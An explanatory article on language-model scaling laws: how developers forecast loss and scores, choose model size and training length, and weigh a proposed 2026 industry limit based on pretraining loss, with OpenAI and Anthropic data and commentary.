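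The researchers project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs, but that compute is 100,000 times the largest in their fit. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model, the one with the accurate CORE forecast, also had a slightly lower loss than predicted, but the comparison at that size still relies on an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer. Tuning also affects the comparison. When the researchers gave the standard transformer's hyperparameters to a simpler version of their architecture, its advantage no longer grew, and a developer who saw only that result could easily have dismissed a good idea.

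Multipliers that grow with scale may be uncommon. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found one when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. The transformer's multiplier was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. But a group of later changes to the transformer gave about the same gain at every scale tested. All these models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the tests could have missed a slow change in the gain.

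Some gains instead shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's parameters during training. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Chen and colleagues cite other work in which one of these optimizers, Muon, kept a 40% advantage across scales once the researchers adjusted its hyperparameters correctly for each size. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from tuning, and the disagreement shows that such trends are hard to measure.

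### Where normalization layers belong

Lourie and colleagues tested whether experiments with very small models could settle where to put a transformer's normalization layers, a question that had taken researchers nearly three years. These layers keep the signals inside a network at a stable size. The original transformer put one after each main step of computation (post-norm), while later models put one before each step (pre-norm).

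The team trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using 128 combinations of hyperparameters at each size for pre-norm and up to 512 for post-norm. All these runs together cost about as much as four or five runs at a billion parameters. They made four checks before comparing the designs:

- Had the search come close to the best hyperparameters? It had for both, but post-norm was much harder to tune.
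- Did tuning get easier as the models grew? It clearly did for pre-norm, but only slightly for post-norm.
- Did models with equal loss have equal scores on easy benchmarks? They did, whichever design they used.
- Did a loss law fitted to the two smaller sizes predict the largest? It did so very well for pre-norm and reasonably well for post-norm.

Pre-norm also had the lower loss over the range the researchers tested, but whether it would stay ahead at larger scales depended on how they extrapolated. The fitted curves crossed, with post-norm better at some larger scale, if each design could have its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both had the same one. Small models can't show which assumption is right, so the researchers relied on the results near the tested range and on how hard post-norm was to tune.

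They chose pre-norm, which matches current practice. The result is encouraging, but they knew the accepted answer before they started. Mixed evidence would be harder to judge without that knowledge.

The researchers use this method only to compare model designs trained on the same data. They compare the designs by loss, which is not a fair measure of ability when the training data differ. To choose training data, a developer needs measures tied to the tasks, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answers, but these measures are noisy.

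### What to settle small and what to check larger

Small runs can settle a choice between models when the developer has tuned each option and the gap is much larger than the noise and holds steady or widens over several sizes. They can also eliminate clearly bad datasets. If the result is close, or the gap shrinks as the models grow, the developer needs to check it with larger runs. Small runs are also less reliable for testing filtering or repetition when the large run will use up the good data, and for testing choices meant to improve an ability that the small models lack.

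A check with larger models doesn't have to include every option. Wang and Kanamori used models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to draw up a short list. For each of seven repetition counts, they measured how far the loss was above that of the best option, fitted a straight line to this gap against the logarithm of model size, and extended the line to the target size. They kept the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps. For both medical and legal text, the list included the best of the seven at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Keeping the top three from the 80-million-parameter models instead would have raised the loss at 520 million by 0.21 on the medical text and 0.66 on the legal text.

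Training only the short-listed options at 520 million parameters would take about 66% less compute than training all seven at that size, even counting the small runs. Three repetition counts picked at random would include the best one in all four cases only about 3% of the time, so the short lists are unlikely to have succeeded by luck. But repetition counts have a natural order, and neighboring counts give similar losses, which makes it easier for a short list to include a good one. Datasets and architectures have no such order, so a developer choosing among those should probably keep a longer list.

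## Setting model size, training length and budget

After choosing a recipe, a developer has to divide the compute between a larger model and more training text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so at a fixed budget, doubling the parameters halves the tokens. Loss is lowest at an intermediate model size, because a very large model is trained on too little text and a very small one has too few parameters to make full use of its text.

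### Finding the best size for a budget

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. First, they trained models of many sizes for four different lengths each, and found which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, trained a range of sizes on each, and found where the curve of loss against size was lowest. Third, they fitted the Chinchilla formula and calculated where its minimum lies. With all three methods, the best numbers of parameters and tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute. With 100 times the compute, the best model therefore has about ten times the parameters and is trained on about ten times the tokens.

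The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, which is 120 × N² when D = 20 × N. Under this rule, a developer with 10^23 FLOPs should train a model with about 29 billion parameters, or √(10^23 / 120), on about 577 billion tokens.

The three methods didn't agree exactly. For Gopher's training compute, the fitted formula gave 40 billion parameters, far fewer than the 70 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla. An error in fitting the formula seems to explain the gap. With the constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula gives about 72 billion parameters for Gopher's compute and 29 billion for 10^23 FLOPs.

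### Why two studies gave different answers

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Many developers followed this advice, and they trained several of the largest models of the time on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

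The two rules soon lead to very different models. Suppose a developer has trained a good model with 10^21 FLOPs, using 2.9 billion parameters and 58 billion tokens, and now has 100 times the compute. The first row of this table shows the model given by Kaplan and colleagues' rule, and the second shows the one given by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. The other rows show smaller models trained with the same 10^23 FLOPs. The losses are calculated with the corrected Chinchilla formula.

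| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 billion | 190 billion | 2 | 2.049 |
| 29 billion | 577 billion | 20 | 2.032 |
| 14 billion | 1.2 trillion | 80 | 2.039 |
| 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 320 | 2.059 |

The 0.017 difference in loss between the first two rows matters because extra compute reduces loss very little at this scale. According to the same formula, a model of the best size could match the loss of the 87-billion-parameter model with about a third less compute.

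Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the disagreement came from the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the shorter runs ended before the learning rate had fallen, which made short training look worse than it was. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced the older result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows the exponent for how the best model size grew with compute on one of their two datasets. An exponent of 0.5 means model size and training tokens grow at the same rate.

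| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting for each size (without decay) | 0.50 |

Learning-rate decay turned out to matter little. Three other choices explain most of the disagreement, all of which affected small models most. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and so understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Their warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than some small models should ideally have been trained on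 in total. Their batches were also so large that small models got only a few hundred updates.

These choices were reasonable for large models, but they distorted the curve at its lower end, so the developers who extrapolated from it built models several times too large.

### How far to trust the ratio

Loss laws have become more accurate since. The *Skaling* formula from August 2026, with its average miss of 0.60% on larger runs, adds a single constant, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

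loss = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula, in which the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. On the paper's two main sets of runs, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45, so parameters and data help more together than separately. The Chinchilla formula was least accurate for models with very many or very few tokens per parameter. This matters when planning a long training run for a small model, as in the last row of the table above.

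The new formula isn't always much better than the Chinchilla formula. On seven runs well beyond the fitted range in both model size and data, its predictions were off by 2.3% on average, compared with 2.5% for the Chinchilla formula. On three such runs from the other set, the errors were 0.7% for the new formula and 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula. On older data, including the original Chinchilla measurements, the two did about equally well.

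Even a 0.6% error is fairly large when choosing a model size. At a loss of 2.03, it amounts to 0.012, nearly twice the predicted difference in loss between the models with 29 and 14 billion parameters. Errors at neighboring sizes probably go in the same direction and partly cancel when the sizes are compared, so a developer can still use a scaling law to choose a sensible size. But the law isn't precise enough to show that 25 billion parameters would beat 29 billion.

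The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the training recipe. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports an optimum of about 4.6 tokens per parameter, rather than the usual 20, for a carefully tuned recipe at 10^18 to 9 × 10^18 FLOPs. At that ratio, the best model for a given compute budget has about twice as many parameters as the usual rule suggests and is trained on fewer than half as many tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues mention other work in which better data lowered the best ratio. With the *Skaling* formula, as compute grew, the best ratio fell on one set of runs and rose on the other.

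*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts and found that the main Chinchilla results held even when the errors were sizable, though systematic errors could make the best ratio change with compute. So 20 tokens per parameter is a sound first guess, and a developer with a new recipe should measure the ratio again at two or three compute budgets. Loss changes so slowly near the optimum that a ratio off by a factor of two raises it only slightly.

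All of this assumes plenty of fresh text. A developer with a fixed dataset has to repeat it, and the best model size keeps growing with compute. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) fits a law for this case that includes the number of passes over the data and the number of models whose predictions are averaged. Under this law, the best setup for 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOPs has about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule gives, counting all the averaged models. The researchers checked their training settings at only up to 16 times the fitted compute, so it is credible that the best size is larger than the Chinchilla rule gives, but the factor of 7,000 is closer to speculation.

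### Smaller models trained for longer

The model size with the lowest loss for a given training budget is often the wrong size to build, because the loss law includes only training compute. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2 × N operations per token, so a model half the size takes about half the compute to run.

In the example with 10^23 FLOPs, the 14-billion-parameter model can match the loss of the 29-billion-parameter one if it trains on about 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 1.2 trillion. That raises the training compute to 1.28 × 10^23 FLOPs, 28% more than the larger model needed. After training, the smaller model uses about 2.9 × 10^10 fewer operations for each token it processes, so it saves as much compute as the extra training used after roughly a trillion tokens. A research model will probably never process that many, though a popular chat service may do so quickly.

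Developers of small models have trained on far more tokens per parameter. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) cites Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, and OLMo 3 7B, trained on 6 trillion, or more than 850 per parameter.

A user who samples several answers to each question has another reason to prefer a small model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts to the loss law and chose size, tokens and attempts together. They fitted this law to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters. In one comparison, every model had the same compute for training and for answering. This allowed a 37-million-parameter model about 27 attempts and a 901-million-parameter model one. The best of the small, long-trained models won on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, the last-word test,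 it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 27% for the best model trained at the Chinchilla ratio.

Success here means that at least one attempt was right, so the advantage is useful only if someone can tell which one. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that, but a person asking a factual question usually can't. The researchers also chose tasks simple enough for tiny models, and 27 attempts would help little on a problem that a small model almost never solves.

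These choices depend on scores as well as loss, but it is usually safer to choose the model size from loss and running costs, then forecast the score of that one model. A developer could also compare sizes by forecast score, for example with the version of Krajewski and colleagues' direct law that treats parameters and tokens as separate variables, but typical forecast errors of a few points are larger than the score difference between most neighboring sizes.

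### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Long pretraining may make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which neither its loss nor its scores before fine-tuning would reveal. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Later checkpoints were always better before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on the Anthropic-HH dataset, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. Its performance was at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

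Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, it did more damage to models trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and after enough pretraining the extra damage outweighs the gain from training longer. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

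The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but this is only weak evidence that larger models avoid it. The billion-parameter model began to show the effect at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger one had seen only about 430. If the effect depends on this ratio, the larger model was trained on far too few tokens to show it.

Checkpoints from a single run also differ in learning rate, which falls as training goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) that this fall is a large part of the cause. They measured sharpness, which is how strongly a small change in the parameters disturbs a model's predictions. In two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of training, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose quickly.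 In one of them, SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning surged at the same time.

That is good evidence that tokens alone don't cause the problem, but falling learning rates can't be the whole cause either. Springer and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters and up to 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile.

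Two other papers from 2026 tested remedies. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) never lowered the learning rate. Compared with whichever ordinary schedule did best on each measure, their 8-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.127 higher. Its average score was 0.8 points lower before fine-tuning but 1.1 points higher afterwards. For a billion-parameter model, the gain after fine-tuning was only 0.3 points, which could easily be noise.

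Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used a method that steers training toward parameters whose near neighbors also have a low loss. It roughly doubles the computation in each step, so they applied it to OLMo-2-1B only for a final 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training. The model lost 31% less of its general ability when they fine-tuned it on math, and 40% less when they compressed its parameters to four bits each.

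The evidence for fragility is fairly strong in small models and thin above 8 billion parameters, but developers should still plan for it. In Yano and colleagues' experiment, the schedule with the worst loss gave the best finished model. A developer can catch such reversals by fine-tuning every model in the ladder with the planned method and forecasting the scores after fine-tuning. The problem may not appear in small models trained at 20 tokens per parameter if the target will train at 1,000, so at least one should be trained at the target's ratio.

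### Planning when the task forecast may be wrong

Loss forecasts are usually accurate enough to justify spending money on a training run. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted a passage describing scaling laws as a powerful tool for attracting investment, because teams could propose runs costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence of getting a valuable system. But an accurate loss forecast doesn't justify the same confidence in task scores, and it justifies even less in sales.

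Some expensive runs have produced worse models than their compute allowed. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. It used roughly 46% more compute than Chinchilla, which later beat it on a large range of tasks with less than a seventh of the parameters. A better loss law would have prevented this mistake about size. Disappointing benchmark scores are a separate problem. Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceding in December 2024 that larger models were improving less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. Clark named no particular run, and he added that progress was continuing because developers had also begun to spend more compute on using the models.

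One way to reduce the risk is to train more mid-sized models, because forecasts get much better as the largest test model approaches the target, but this also takes the most compute. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder took 3.2% of the compute of its smaller target, so a developer who built such a ladder for each of 31 recipes would use about as much compute as the final run. This helps explain how experiments can dominate the cost of developing a model, as Lourie and colleagues report. Fitting loss laws can also take a lot of compute. The 302 runs behind one of the *Skaling* fits used 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, about 12 times as much as the largest run in that collection. A smaller set, which varied the data only for small models and the size only for short runs, used a tenth of that and gave comparable accuracy with the new formula. The Chinchilla formula did much worse on the smaller set.

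The developer can also pay for part of the run, test a checkpoint and then decide whether to continue. A mid-run checkpoint usually looks worse than it should because the learning rate is still high. For a fairer test, the developer can copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate, fine-tune it, and compare it with ladder models tested at the same point.

*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes a set of models that researchers pretrained on 140 billion tokens and then trained on 10 billion more to handle very long documents. The models' scores before the second stage largely failed to predict their scores on long documents after it. If the product depends on long documents, the test copy has to go through the second stage too.

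### A worked plan

In this invented example, a company wants its own model for handling insurance claims. It already rents a model that scores 60% on its internal test. A model of its own would be worth $250,000 if it scored at least 60%, and nothing otherwise. The final run would take 10^23 FLOPs and cost $200,000. Because the company expects heavy use, it chooses the 14-billion-parameter model with 80 tokens per parameter, and it builds its ladder at the same ratio:

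| Runs | Compute per run (FLOPs) | Parameters | Tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10^19 | 140 million | 12 billion | $1,300 |
| 8 | 10^20 | 460 million | 37 billion | $1,600 |
| 2 | 10^21 | 1.4 billion | 115 billion | $4,000 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^21 | 3.2 billion | 260 billion | $10,000 |

Most of the 64 smallest runs are for tuning. The ladder costs about $17,000, or 8% of the cost of the final run, and its largest model uses a twentieth of the target's compute. After fine-tuning every size, the company forecasts a score of 64%, with an 80% chance that the score falls between 60% and 68%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching 60% is 90%. The run would then bring in $225,000 on average and cost $200,000, so the company should go ahead.

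If the range is twice as wide, from 56% to 72%, the forecast is still 64%, but the chance of reaching 60% falls to 74%. The average return is then $185,000, so the company should not commit the whole $200,000.

The company could instead pay $60,000 for the first 30% of the run, test a fine-tuned copy of the model, and stop if the copy fails. Suppose that 90% of runs that would succeed pass this test, and 20% of runs that would fail also pass. The table shows the average profit, excluding the cost of the ladder and the small cost of the test.

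| 80% range | Chance of success | Commit everything | Stop if the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 68% | 90% | $25,000 | $26,000 |
| 56% to 72% | 74% | −$15,000 | $6,000 |

The test is barely worthwhile if the range is narrow, but if the range is wide, it turns an expected loss into a small expected profit. The company could instead spend $20,000 on a test model trained with 10^22 FLOPs. If that brought the range back to its original width, the company would go on to the final run about 60% of the time and make about $4,000 on average.

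The narrow range is probably optimistic. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for single benchmarks missed by about four points on average. Errors of that size imply an 80% range of more than six points either way and a 79% chance of reaching 60%. The company needs an 80% chance to break even, so a forecast of ordinary accuracy would leave it almost undecided.

The company should write down its stopping rule before training starts. Continuing makes sense if the chance of success is greater than the remaining cost divided by $250,000. This threshold is 80% at the start, 56% after 30% of the run, and 32% after 60%. It falls because the company can't get back what it has already spent, so a run that wasn't worth starting may still be worth finishing. With the wide range, a failed test at the 30% mark lowers the chance of success to about 26%, which is below the 56% threshold, so the company should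 stop.

The company should also avoid promising customers a score of 64%, because it has an even chance of falling short. It could promise 56% with about 90% confidence, but the rented model already does better than that. A firm release date is risky too, since under the wide range the company would stop the run early about 28% of the time and have nothing to release. The company can tell customers when it will run the test and announce a score only after measuring it.

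## Comparing models by loss and setting limits by it

Developers can forecast loss well enough to choose a model's size. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies also use loss to set a limit, agreeing not to go below a certain value until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would work best if models with the same loss had the same abilities, whoever built them.

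### When equal loss means equal ability

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this idea in *LLMs on the Line* (2025). They plotted models' loss on one text against their loss on other texts and on benchmark answers, then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved. Model size and hyperparameters made little difference. Neither did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Changing the pretraining data did move the curve. Lourie and colleagues call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. They report that it also holds across tokenizers, although raw losses per token can't be compared directly.

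This helps a developer who wants to compare two architectures on the same data. It helps less with setting a limit for rival companies to share, because they train on different data and each company changes its data from one generation of models to the next. The study also measured ability mainly by the loss on benchmark answers, and a model can lower that loss while getting more questions wrong.

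Models can even have the same loss and the same training data but different abilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues produced such models on purpose in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023). They trained models to fill in missing words in simplified text generated by artificial grammars or another language model. Because they knew the true probability of each word, they could tell when a model had practically reached the lowest possible loss. They then kept training it, used a larger model, or switched to a different training algorithm. These changes could not lower the loss further, but they affected how well the models performed after adapting to new tasks. The better models were usually less sensitive to small changes in their parameters.

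The two results don't really conflict. Liu and colleagues' models had almost reached the lowest possible loss on their simplified text, while ordinary language models are still well above it. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on each task before testing them, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not do. This difference can matter in practice, since longer pretraining made one of Springer and colleagues' models worse after fine-tuning. Equal loss therefore seems to be a good guide to what two models can do straight after pretraining on the same data, but a less reliable one after more training.

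### How far reinforcement learning raises scores

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so the loss can't reflect anything the model gains there.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a scaling law for this stage in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the score during training:

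score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R is the score before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute spent on it so far. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, but many only changed how quickly the score approached it.

A recipe that does better early can have a lower ceiling. In this invented example, both recipes start from a score of 30% and have s = 1. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 60% and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

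| GPU-hours | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 36% |
| 4,000 | 46% | 45% |
| 16,000 | 49% | 54% |
| 64,000 | 50% | 58% |

A developer who stopped the comparison at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe for a long run. Fitting the curve can prevent this mistake, but only if the data extend far enough to show where the score is leveling off.

In the largest test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well, which is useful for deciding whether to continue a run. But the curve was extrapolated by a factor of two within one run, and the model was scored on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. The result doesn't establish that small models can predict how much a large one will gain, or that the gain will carry over to other tasks.

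Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) did compare sizes in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, training Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters on math problems. Larger models learned more from the same amount of compute or data, although this advantage showed signs of leveling off. Neither study predicts the final score from the pretraining loss, and a regulator would need that prediction to translate a limit on loss into a limit on what finished models can do.

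### The best scores at each compute budget

Another approach is to look at what many developers have already achieved after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* collected about 5,000 existing benchmark results and tested more than 2,000 further models, most of them open. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed. The fitted curve is again S-shaped:

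boundary = F + G × σ(a + b × log C)

C is pretraining compute, σ rises from 0 to 1, F is the lowest score and F + G is the highest. The researchers fitted the curve near the top of the scores, rather than through the middle, by penalizing it about 49 times as much for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it. At 10^24 FLOPs, the curve was at 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

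The researchers fitted these boundaries to models from one period and tested them on models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point shortfall is large here, because it can double the share of models that beat the boundary from 2% to 4%. The test also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it does not show that the curves can forecast the scores of larger models.

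On the hardest math problems, later models kept exceeding the earlier boundary, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated what the same pretraining compute could achieve. Models straight after pretraining were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on math and instruction following. A limit on pretraining would therefore probably restrict what models know more effectively than how well they reason or follow instructions.

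### OpenAI's loss levels

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most training methods draw on abilities that a model has already gained by learning to predict text. If so, perplexity measures the source of those abilities. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. For models from GPT-3.5 onward, the company measures it on internal code kept out of the training data.

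Pachocki reported log-perplexity, which is the same as loss, and linked certain levels of it to abilities. The levels appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Most of the descriptions below come from a Chinese news article, 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*.

| Loss | Perplexity | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
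| about 0.91 | 2.48 | effective step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| below 0.80 | below 2.23 | major advances in cybersecurity and higher math |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | solving a series of open math problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | unknown abilities, expected but not yet observed |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.97 partly because code is often repetitive, which makes many of its tokens easy to predict.

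Under the agreement Pachocki proposes, companies would base the limits on loss and other measurements. Before crossing a limit, they might have to develop, for example, a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

There is a good case for including loss in such an agreement. It improves even when a benchmark is too hard or too easy to separate models, and developers can forecast it before a run begins. A company could therefore plan a run to keep its loss above the limit, instead of discovering afterwards that it had built a model it wasn't ready to control. Loss also falls when algorithms improve, which a limit on compute would miss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, making this last point.

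The weakest part of the case is the link between loss levels and abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out in the same collection of comments that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's table describes one company's models in hindsight. Even the prediction for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is only that important abilities will appear, not which ones.

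Another problem is that nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges. If the irreducible loss were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the reducible loss, compared with only 15% if it were 0.30. Equal steps in loss may therefore represent very different amounts of progress, and a small step near the minimum could bring a large change in ability.

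### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its data, METR fitted a line with one bend to it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a company almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

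The exact factor is uncertain because there are only 13 models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from about four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. OpenAI also concedes that it has little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement.

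A change of tokenizer could explain part of the slow period before 2026. GPT-4o used a newer tokenizer than GPT-4, and it isn't clear that OpenAI corrected for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on the old scale, and the two apparently flat years would include some progress. This wouldn't explain the fast fall in 2026, unless the tokenizer changed again.

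The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary cause. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years and overcame the problems in early 2026. It could then apply two years of research at once and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. If so, the fast fall is partly a one-time catch-up, and extrapolating it over several years would be a mistake.

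Anthropic's loss curve somewhat supports this explanation. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during OpenAI's slow period. But catching up doesn't rule out a lasting acceleration. Pachocki writes that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms and that a wave of fundamental advances could come as early as 2027.

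The two main capability indexes did not rise faster when the loss began to fall faster. Epoch AI, a research organization, and METR each combine results from many tests into a single score for every model. If those scores depended on loss alone, a sevenfold change in how fast the loss fell should have clearly bent their trends too. In a research note from December 5, METR suggests that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. OpenAI may have relied more on that skill in some years and more on pretraining in others, so that overall scores rose more steadily than the gains from either one. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note received less review than its usual reports.

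The opposite mismatch seems to have happened earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in the middle or second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. OpenAI's loss barely moved during its speedup. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came after pretraining, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

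### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first-named author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published his company's loss curve and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that companies should share measures of progress. But he argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses gains from reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and a cap on it could push them toward more reinforcement learning.

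oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists Kaplan's main examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The explainer *Epoch AI* says this version's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, and that it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the scores. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the Claude models' losses with OpenAI's.

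The examples are still strong evidence that loss can't measure the ability of a finished model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

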